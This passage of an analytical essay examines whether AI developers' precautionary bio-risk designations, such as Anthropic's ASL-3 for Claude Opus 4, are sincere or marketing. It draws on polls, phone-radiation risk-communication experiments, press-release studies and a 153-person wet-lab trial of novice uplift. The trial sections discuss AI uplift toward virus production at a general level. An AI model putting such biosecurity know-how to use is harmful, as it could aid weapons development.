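If the publicity were worth $5 million, a cynical developer would lose $7.5 million by designating its model, so it would not do so. A sincere developer that valued the reduced risk at $40 million would still gain substantially, so a designation would be evidence that the developer was sincere. If the publicity were worth $20 million, both developers would designate their models and outsiders could not use the label to tell them apart. At the same profit margin, Anthropic would need only $25 million in extra sales, or a little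 over 1% of its revenue, to cover the cost of the filters. A prominent launch story could quite possibly bring in that much.

The computing cost alone is therefore too small to show that the warning was sincere. Lost customers and staff time could raise the total considerably, but Anthropic has not published figures for either. Much of the work was also finished by launch day, and money already spent can't deter a company from making an announcement, although the decision to spend it is some evidence of what the company expected.

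Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence. Most of the publicity from a launch comes within days, while the filters go on costing money and annoying customers. In July 2026, more than a year after the decision, Anthropic still planned to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that reach the threshold. That is hard to explain if the purpose was launch publicity. It isn't conclusive, because removing the safeguards could have brought bad publicity, so even a company that adopted them as marketing would have had a reason to keep them.

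Anthropic restricted the safeguards to Opus 4, but this is only weak evidence about whether the designation was a precaution or marketing, because a company seeking publicity would also have attached the warning to its flagship model.

The documents fit a more ordinary commercial motive, avoiding a delayed release, better than they fit publicity. Anthropic wrote in its report that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Under its policy, the company could not use the ordinary safeguards until it had made the case that they were enough. With the ASL-3 safeguards ready, it could release Opus 4 in May and continue testing afterwards. Perrigo reported Anthropic's own version of this argument, that the policy gives it an economic incentive to build safeguards in time because otherwise it could not release new models and might lose customers.

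A company that wants to release a model quickly has a commercial motive, but no reason to pretend to be uncertain. If its tests had clearly ruled out the danger, it could have launched just as early without paying for the filters. So the desire for a quick release can explain a precautionary designation without casting doubt on the developer's statement that it could not rule out the risk.

### Pressure in the other direction

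When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, Karnofsky said he had felt very strong pressure to conclude that its models lacked the capabilities described in the higher thresholds and that the safeguards were on track. Those thresholds covered substantial help to state weapons programmes and highly automated AI research. His account counts against the marketing reading, because if danger helped sell models, Anthropic's staff should have been pleased to see a model approach those thresholds.

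Anthropic's leadership expected a reasonable chance of reaching the capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required safeguards in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have done great damage to the company. He thought it would also do the public little good, since an isolated slowdown based on uncertain evidence would mostly look like crying wolf. He does not believe that the pressure to avoid such a declaration led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

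Karnofsky is not neutral, since he works for Anthropic, had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, and used this pressure as an argument for dropping the old commitments. But he also admitted that the commercial consequences of a risk assessment weighed on the people making it. That does not flatter the company, and an employee who wanted only to defend Anthropic could have left it out.

His account also concerns higher thresholds than the one behind the Opus 4 decision. In May 2025 Anthropic had its safeguards ready and could sell the model as soon as it applied them. The company may well have found it easy to admit uncertainty when doing so meant adding a set of filters, and much harder when it meant halting development. This would be consistent with a limited version of the marketing theory, in which companies advertise the dangers that disrupt their business little and play down the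 others. But on that view, people should be at least as suspicious when a developer says a model is safely below a threshold that would halt its work as when it issues a warning that requires only minor changes.

### What the public believes

Polls suggest that most Americans do not regard warnings about AI as a sales technique, though the available questions concern extinction rather than designations. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reported a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 26% of respondents said AI leaders were warning of existential risks as a marketing stunt. About half thought the leaders sincerely believed their warnings, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet (*ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*). The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September.

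The poll's timing may have affected the answers. An Anthropic researcher had just publicly resigned over the risk of extinction, and Amodei had published a call to slow down AI development the day before the poll began. People who had heard about the resignation may have been more willing than usual to believe that the industry was sincere.

The poll also suggests that some people see the warnings as marketing without dismissing the danger. While 26% of respondents called the warnings a marketing stunt, only 22% rated the chance that AI could destroy humanity as very small or zero, so at least 4% called them a stunt without rating the risk that low. Sampling error could account for a group this small, but the two views are consistent.

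People can believe that the warnings are sincere and still distrust the companies. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In a CBS survey the previous May, large majorities thought that AI companies encouraged people to use AI in order to gain power and replace human workers, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Much of the public's distrust therefore conflicts with the marketing reading, because people more often suspect the companies of doing too little about a danger than of inventing one.

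### What proof of a motive would change

Even people who study Anthropic closely disagree about its motives. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely concerned but considered its mission hypocritical because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Both could be right, since people can benefit from a belief they sincerely hold.

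Suppose a leaked memo showed that Anthropic had decided to designate Opus 4 for publicity, regardless of the test results. The label would then be worthless as evidence about the model. But unless the memo also showed that someone had tampered with the results, they would still support the original conclusion that Anthropic could not rule the danger out. The memo also could not show whether Opus 4 was able to help a novice make a weapon.

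## What experiments show about precautionary messages and press releases

News stories about the 2025 designations differed in too many ways to show whether any particular wording led people to misread a designation. Researchers can test this by giving randomly assigned groups texts that differ in only one respect. Nobody appears to have done so with an AI safety level, but psychologists have tested messages about mobile phones this way for two decades. Many health authorities recommend precautions against the radio waves from phones and masts while saying there is no proof of harm. This advice poses a similar puzzle to the news that a developer has protected a model without knowing whether it is dangerous.

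### The first experiments on mobile phones

A precaution could reassure people by showing that someone is looking after their health, or alarm them by suggesting that the danger is real. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested which effect is stronger in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, and knew of no earlier test. They gave 246 people, mostly young students and employees of the University of Innsbruck, a short text about "electrosmog" (a popular name for electromagnetic fields). Everyone read that an international commission considered the current exposure limits adequate. One group read about no precautions, and the rest read about one of three: the commission's advice to keep exposure from phones as low as possible, local demands to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to tighten some of its limits tenfold. Participants then rated how threatened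 they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

People who read about a precaution felt more threatened on average. Which precaution they read about made little difference, but the increase for the advice to keep exposure low narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect was modest, since the published test statistic implies that the precautions accounted for just under 5% of the variation in people's ratings.

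Another experiment, with 84 people, tested the precaution of involving residents in deciding where masts should go. This precaution did not significantly raise the feeling of threat, but it lowered trust in the protection of public health by roughly half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The evidence is weak because the sample was small and the drop in trust would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for testing three outcomes.

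In both experiments, some participants also read a sentence reporting that some scientists saw substantial uncertainties about whether current protection was sufficient. The sentence had no significant effect on any of the ratings, even though such uncertainty is the reason for taking precautions. Wiedemann and Schütz found this surprising and suggested that the sentence may have been too weak. If people react to a precaution but ignore the reason for it, a news story that mentions a developer's uncertainty in one sentence may leave much the same impression as a story that omits it. But the larger experiment could have missed effects smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. The sentence also cast doubt on the existing protection, whereas OpenAI, in its disclaimer about "definitive evidence", calls the danger unproven, and a disclaimer of that kind might work better.

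### Later experiments

Researchers who repeated the test with more people mostly found smaller effects. In *When precaution creates misunderstandings*, Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013) found only partial support for the idea that precautions raise perceived risk, and none for the idea that they reassure people. In *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*, Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2019) pooled the experiments they had found by March 2017. On average, information about precautions raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26) and of masts by 0.17 (0.10 to 0.24).

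An effect of 0.16 is small. If you pick at random one person who has read about a precaution and one who has not, the person who read about it would see the greater risk about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if reading about it had no effect.

A study would need about 1,200 people in two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, so some of the studies that found no effect are weak evidence against one. Cousin and Siegrist (2011), in *Cell Phones and Health Concerns*, gave Swiss participants booklets about mobile phones. Readers became more concerned about phones and remained so two weeks later, but leaving out the precautionary advice made no significant difference. Cousin and Siegrist concluded that information of any kind had raised concern. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, also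 found no significant effect of precautionary advice, in an experiment with 1,717 Australians. But they split the participants into six groups, and a comparison between two groups of about 290 would detect an effect of 0.16 only about half the time.

The most serious challenge to the early results is *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026), a study with more than 700 people in each group. The researchers predicted that advice on reducing exposure from one's own phone would increase worry and reduce trust, but it did neither to a significant degree. Average worry on a seven-point scale was 3.44 among people who had read the advice and 3.31 among those who had not, and trust was almost identical. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) reports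 a similar experiment by much the same team, in which the advice raised only one measure of perceived risk, and only in Germany.

| Experiment | Participants | Who takes the precaution | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedemann and Schütz, on limits and advice | 246 in Austria | Mostly authorities | Rose |
| Wiedemann and Schütz, on involving residents | 84 in Austria | Local authorities | No significant change |
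| Wiedemann and colleagues | 3,902 students in nine countries | Authorities | Rose in some comparisons |
| Cousin and Siegrist | 408 in Switzerland | Phone users | No significant change |
| Boehmert and colleagues | 1,717 in Australia | Phone users | No significant change |
| Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues, 2025 | 1,448 in Germany and Greece | Phone users | One measure rose, in Germany only |
| Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues, 2026 | 2,169 in Germany and Greece | Phone users | One of three measures rose |

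The experiments in the table may disagree because they tested different kinds of precaution. The early ones mostly concerned measures that authorities take, while the later ones told people what they could do themselves, such as using a headset. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues think that practical advice may give people a sense of control, whereas official measures may leave them feeling at the mercy of others. They note that nobody has compared the two directly. If they are right, the early results are the better guide to AI designations, because someone who reads that a chatbot might help a terrorist can't do anything about it.

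### Danger with and without the precaution

The one measure that rose in the 2026 experiment is especially relevant to AI. The researchers asked people how dangerous phone radiation is if they take no precautions, and the average answer rose from 3.90 to 4.26 among those who had read the advice, an effect of 0.27 standard deviations. The advice made no significant difference when the question assumed that they did take precautions.

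An AI designation concerns what a model might do without safeguards. If people react to it as they did to the advice about phones, they will think the model without safeguards is more dangerous but won't become more worried about the released product. That would be a more sensible interpretation than that of IBTimes UK, which called the released version of ChatGPT agent a high bio-risk tool. But the experiment may exaggerate how well people distinguish the two risks because, as the researchers acknowledge, asking about danger both with and without precautions implies that the answers should differ.

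A rise in perceived risk isn't necessarily a mistake either, since a designation is some evidence of danger, as in the invented example of twenty models. Someone who feels a little more threatened when they hear of a precaution may be drawing a reasonable conclusion from the behaviour of people who know more, but reading the designation as proof of danger goes further than that.

None of these experiments asked people directly what they thought scientists had established. Wiedemann and Schütz came closest by asking how good the scientific knowledge about electrosmog was. If many participants had taken the precautions as proof of harm, they might have rated that knowledge more highly, but the ratings did not change significantly. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people treat precautions as proof, because the question was so vague.

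### Whether an explanation helps

Explaining the reason for a precaution may not reassure people. In the Australian experiment, one group read that the advice was meant only to give concerned people a way to reduce their exposure. This did not significantly change how dangerous they thought phones were. Another group read why the precautions worked. They rated phones used without precautions as 0.33 standard deviations more dangerous than did people who had read only the advice. A developer that describes in detail how well its filters work might likewise make the unfiltered model seem more dangerous.

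Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues tested the explanation closest to the one AI developers give. In their 2026 experiment, some participants read that prevention deals with known risks, while precaution means protecting people when a risk is unproven. These participants saw no less risk than those who read only the practical advice. They saw more risk than those who read neither, by 0.13 to 0.28 standard deviations across all three measures.

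The length of the text may explain this. People who read the explanation spent about nine minutes on the survey, compared with six and a half for people who read only the basic information. Those who read the explanation may have thought harder about the danger or taken the extra detail as a sign that it was serious.

The researchers measured how much danger people saw. A caveat could help people understand that a danger is unproven even if they still feel uneasy about it, so these results are not a reason to leave the caveat out of a news story.

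### Different reactions to the same words

Averages can hide opposite reactions. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft quote a British focus group study in which one participant found it "quite contradictory" to report no evidence of risk and then recommend caution. Another said of the authorities, "I'm sure they know more than they're letting on". The second comment comes close to reading the precaution as proof, since it treats the precaution as a sign that the authorities are hiding what they know. Such suspicion may not be typical, since people in the 2026 experiment found the information more consistent when it included precautionary advice.

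In his doctoral thesis, *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, Böhmert (2018) reports that focus group members who were already concerned tended to worry about the precautions, while those who had paid less attention to the risk were somewhat reassured. He also describes a British survey about a government leaflet on phones. For each precaution, between 40% and 50% of people said it had increased their sense of risk, and between 20% and 30% said it had reduced it. Self-reports like these are less reliable than an experiment, because people may not know what changed their minds, but they show that the same message can raise some people's sense of risk and lower others'.

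Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann's review also found that people who already see a high risk interpret verbal descriptions of uncertainty differently from people who do not. "Cannot rule out" is open to different interpretations because people have to supply the probability themselves. Even when the statement is accurate, someone who already fears AI may misread it as a reluctant admission, and someone who distrusts AI companies may misread it as an empty phrase.

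The International Agency for Research on Cancer's well-known label for phone radiation, "possibly carcinogenic to humans", poses a similar problem. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues explain that the agency uses this category when a causal link is credible but it cannot confidently rule out chance, bias or the influence of other factors. The agency has therefore found a worrying pattern that may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic, by contrast, could not rule out the danger itself, which in principle can happen without any worrying pattern if the tests are too weak to show that the model is safe. Anthropic did have some worrying results for Claude Opus 4, but people cannot learn that from the phrase "could not rule out" alone.

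It is unclear whether admitting uncertainty makes people more worried. It raised perceived risk and made the message less credible in a 2012 study by Longman and colleagues, cited by Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft, but the sentence about uncertainty in the Innsbruck experiments had no effect. If Longman's result applied to AI, a developer's caveat could encourage both misreadings by making the model seem more dangerous and the company less believable.

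### Where exaggeration enters the news

Most people learn about a designation from journalists, so it also matters how closely news stories follow an announcement. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined whether distortions in health news began with journalists or were already in the press releases. They compared 462 releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the original scientific papers and 668 news stories.

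Many of the exaggerations in health news were already in the press releases. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) describe the earlier finding as a strong association between exaggeration in the news and similar exaggeration in the releases. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, they repeated the comparison with releases from 2014 and 2015. In the new study, they looked for advice, causal claims and conclusions about humans from research on other species that went beyond the original paper. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, point out that journalists do not deserve all the blame, because scientists approve university releases.

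This is a reason to look for the source of a misleading story in the company's own words. It fits Nolan's story about ChatGPT agent, which quoted an OpenAI researcher's remark that the risk was "very real". It explains much less about the missing caveats. CNBC and Axios had access to the same announcement, but only CNBC reported Anthropic's caveat about Opus 4, so the announcement's wording cannot account for the difference.

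The exaggerated university releases did not appear to attract more news coverage. If that also held for AI companies, exaggerating a danger would be a poor way to get attention, which counts a little against the view that precautionary designations are marketing. But a release about a single health study is very different from the launch of a flagship AI model, and a company may care more about the content of the coverage than the amount.

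The comparison also cannot prove that exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news. A press officer and a journalist might each exaggerate a striking result independently, or a scientist might make the same inflated claim to both. Something similar could have happened with Opus 4, since Kaplan had spoken to TIME before the announcement.

Random assignment can separate these explanations. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial of 312 health-related press releases from nine press offices. Of these, 89 served as a control group. In 64, the researchers matched the headline and main claims to the evidence, using strong wording for experiments and cautious wording for correlational studies. They added an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect to another 79, and made both changes to the remaining 80.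 Like the caveat about Opus 4, such a statement identifies a conclusion that the evidence does not support. The trial also tested the common assumption that caution makes journalists lose interest.

AI developers could not easily copy this design. They announce only a few designations a year, far too few to randomly assign different wordings and compare the resulting news coverage. But researchers could randomly assign readers to different versions of a story.

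### The missing experiment on AI labels

No experiment published by October 2026 appears to have tested how people understand AI safety levels, system cards or developers' precautionary warnings, though one may have gone unnoticed in such a fast-growing literature. The nearest work tests other kinds of wording. The survey experiment *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked people for their views on AI before and after they read a packet of material. Most of the packets described AI systems either with or without human terms. One, called "Doomsday", contained articles about severe, large-scale risks, and the researchers included it to check whether a single reading session could shift opinions at all. Even a large shift would be weak evidence about how people respond to designations, because those articles emphasise danger, while a designation reports a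 safeguard and an unanswered question.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compares a card presenting the risks and benefits of an AI system with a conventional report. The researchers used two hypothetical systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a licence plate detector, which EU law places in its high-risk and limited-risk categories. Those categories depend on what a system does and what data it uses, whereas OpenAI's "High" is a level of ability that ChatGPT agent may or may not have reached. People could easily confuse the two kinds of label, but the study was not designed to test this.

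Researchers could run a cheap, direct test of how people read these designations. They could show one group the Axios sentence about "Level 3" and another group CNBC's account of a precaution, adding the caveat for half of each group. They would then ask what Anthropic had found out about the model, how likely it was that the model could help someone make a weapon, and whether the company believed its own warning. Answers to the first question would show whether people took the designation as proof of the capability. Answers to the last would show whether they took it as marketing, in the sense of a warning the company didn't believe. Answers about likelihood would show whether people had learned anything from the label, which we can't determine from the phone experiments or the news stories.

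## What trials and later assessments showed about biological capability

The best evidence on whether the models had the dangerous biological capability is a laboratory trial from the summer of 2025. Novices who could use Claude Opus 4 and similar models were no more likely to finish the main tasks than novices who had only the internet. But so few people finished in either group that the models could have helped a good deal without the trial detecting it. More than a year after the designations, nobody has shown whether the models had the capability.

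### What the companies' tests left out

Three weeks after Anthropic's decision, Ho and Berg assessed eight AI developers' biological tests for Epoch AI, a research institute. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its ASL-3 protections. These conclusions are compatible because most of the tests could rule out a dangerous capability but not confirm one. By mid-2025 the leading models were beating experts on most of the public tests, so those tests could no longer rule it out.

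This verdict contradicts both readings of the designation, but it rests on documents that Ho and Berg said they largely had to take on trust. They suspected that developers were more tempted to under-report dangerous capabilities than to exaggerate them, because reporting them brings extra safety work. As far as they knew, four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they ran biological tests. The lack of a designation for one of those companies' models told the public very little, because a developer that doesn't test for a capability never has to admit that it cannot rule it out.

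The tests also left out most hands-on laboratory work. Biologists rely on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Written questions can test some of this knowledge, but not manual skill. They also don't test whether someone could get access to a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. Ho and Berg thought sceptics might be overstating these obstacles, since virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other skills, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

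A novice may fail to get knowledge out of a model that has it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported on a study in which novices with AI models scored 28% on SecureBio's virology test, on which experts average about 22%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices may have used different models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people use only part of what a model can do. Newer tests have not solved this problem. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions are no longer informative about new models, though the models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk.

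Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) discusses the gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work. It describes a 2024 laboratory trial with eight participants, some of whom had a version of Claude while the others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, and the company took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. It acknowledged that such a small trial, using fairly basic procedures, could not support much of a conclusion either way.

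The post makes it hard to argue that Anthropic was inventing a danger. It includes a result that did not support the company's concern, describes an AI-assisted attack as a low-probability event, and says in a footnote that Anthropic's own staff disagree about the size of the risk. In 2026, after a biosecurity expert told the New York Times that an unnamed company's chatbot had given him chilling advice about a pathogen, Anthropic played down the danger. According to Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, Anthropic's Alex Sanderford replied that "plausible-sounding text" was very different from what someone would need to act. Critics could say the same of the evidence behind the Opus 4 designation, which was mostly text.

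### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what novices could do in a real laboratory. The team, mostly from the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no biology teaching. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

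The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Together, these tasks represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Participants with AI access could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers, so the trial is relevant to the ASL-3 decision, which also concerned the unfiltered model. But participants could switch between models, so the results do not isolate the effect of Opus 4. The trial is less informative about the other 2025 designations because its list of models does not include ChatGPT agent or mention Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by name.

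| Measure | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The cell task provides the best evidence that the models helped. If they had made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would have appeared by chance about 6% of the time, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The gap among participants who attended regularly met that standard. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two sets of participants, so one borderline success is not surprising.

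People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A group that does better at the early steps will therefore tend to stay ahead at the later ones.

### Why the result settles so little

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, or about 14 and 31 people. Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group did. Each participant changes a group's completion rate by 1.3 percentage points, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

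The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or raising them more than two and a half times. The team calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Five people in the internet group finished, so about 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant.

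The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. On this estimate, the odds are about six to one that AI helps rather than hinders, but the help could be anything from negligible to substantial. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, and unplanned analyses generally leave more room to find a pattern, although several alternative models produced similar overall estimates.

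The laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62 cannot be judged against the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable in its earlier trial of written plans, because Hong and colleagues compared people's chances of success, while Anthropic compared average marks. A figure below 2.8 therefore does not clear Opus 4. The 2025 policy never specified how much a model would have to raise a novice's chances in the laboratory to count as significant help. A rise from 6% to 12% might matter little if only a handful of people ever tried to make a weapon, but a great deal if thousands did.

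An uplift in the laboratory also does not necessarily raise the risk of an attack by the same factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The trial differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants got a laboratory and materials for free, and the researchers had split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and carry out the whole process without those simplifications. But participants had only 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and could not study the subject at home, while the attacker in Anthropic's definition of CBRN-3 has up to a year.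 Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is still informative. Before the results came out, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the trial's co-author Luca Righetti wrote that the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. That was sensible, because the trial makes a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025 less likely. Anyone who had taken the designations as proof of such an uplift should have become less confident.

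### Why the participants failed

The low completion rates could mean that laboratory work is too hard to learn from text, or that the models gave bad advice. Better models could quickly fix bad advice, but they may not help much if the obstacle is manual skill. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often made mistakes in the DNA task. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a 2026 paper for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the participants' notebooks and conversations to see how much those mistakes mattered.

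When Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people in the AI group had used in their last attempt at the DNA task, they found that only 29 had both the right pieces of DNA and the right method. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41% of those 29. The original analysis had suggested a success rate of 21%, and a serious lack of manual skill, because it counted all 56 people who had asked for the right materials. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right.

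The true effect of good advice is probably smaller than that comparison suggests. People who chose the right DNA may have been more capable or more careful, so those who chose wrong might have done worse in the lab even with the same materials. Still, the models had evidently failed at a part of the task that required no manual skill.

The bad advice identified in the reanalysis is a reason to doubt that mid-2025 models could reliably guide a novice, so it counts against reading the Opus 4 designation as proof that the model could. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. Confirming that prediction would require another trial.

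In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity experts risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group managed the cell task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But hardly anyone completed all three core tasks in the eight weeks, so inexperience was still a considerable obstacle.

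### How people reported the trial

Treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety is the opposite mistake to reading a designation as proof of danger. For example, a reader might conclude from a finding of "no significant difference" that the models had no dangerous capability.

The Hindustan Times story made a weaker claim. It reported that AI models "provided no significant uplift" in the trial, gave the number of completions, and concluded that models "still have some way to go" as laboratory assistants. But the word "significant" can mislead people who also know about the ASL-3 decision. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can "significantly help" a novice, meaning help a lot. In statistics, a significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce. "No significant uplift" therefore sounds as if the trial ruled out what Anthropic could not, although a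 trial this small could easily have missed a large effect.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary, avoids the problem by reporting no "statistically significant advantage" on the most demanding measure and mentioning the positive trend in the other results. Hong and colleagues were less careful in the abstract of the scientific paper, where they wrote that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That is a stronger claim than a confidence interval reaching 2.62 supports. Rodriguez and colleagues also took the absence of uplift for granted by asking in their title why the models didn't uplift novices. As with health news, a journalist who overstated this result could have taken the overstatement from the researchers themselves.

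Quantum Zeitgeist's headline, *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*, overstates how much AI helped. It gives the AI group's best result but omits the 55% success rate of novices who had only the internet. The story itself does report no significant overall improvement.

These few examples show that people could misread the trial in both directions, but not how often. None is a news story that took the result as proof that the models were harmless.

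### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that those tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" to get more evidence, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such a study was complete.

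Karnofsky was blunter in a personal post on the same day. He wrote that more than nine months after Anthropic had lost confidence that the risk was low, "we still lack compelling evidence that it is high either", despite a well-resourced randomised trial.

Neither named the trial, but it was very probably the one by Hong and colleagues. In September 2025, Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues list the same two organisations as funders. However, Karnofsky described the results as "forthcoming" on 24 February, while the paper is dated 18 February. He may have written that passage earlier.

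If it was the same trial, Anthropic helped pay for the best available test of its own warning and then did not claim the result as vindication. The industry funding is a reason for some caution, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance.

Anthropic's account also weakens the accusation that it used the designations to obtain favourable rules. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act, but it now conceded that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action. The admission also served Anthropic's interests, because the company used it to justify a policy with fewer binding commitments. Still, a company that wanted people to treat the designation as proof would have been unlikely to publish it.

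### What "treated as having CB-1 capabilities" means

Anthropic changed the thresholds and the wording for its stronger models of 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February rewrite divided chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones. The system cards call the threshold for non-novel weapons CB-1 and that for novel weapons CB-2.

CB-1 is close to the chemical and biological part of the old CBRN-3 threshold, but specifies weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets CB-2 much higher. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The weapon would have to be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

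In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", but not CB-2 capabilities. It used almost the same words in September for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

Taken literally, Anthropic's statement is another precaution. "We treat the model as having" a capability describes how the company behaves, as OpenAI's "treat this launch as High capability" did in 2025. Anthropic's statement is true whether the company has established the capability, thinks it likely, or merely cannot rule it out.

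Other evidence suggests that Anthropic had become more confident that its models had crossed the threshold. *RSP Evaluations*, an outsider's notes on the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, summarises the CB-1 result as "Threshold Likely Crossed". Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic evaluated under the new policy. If the summary is fair, Anthropic had gone from being unable to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold to thinking that at least one probably had. However, the notes are second-hand, and even a likely crossing does not establish the capability. The wording for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 is therefore best read as a precaution that may have more evidence behind it than the one for Opus 4.

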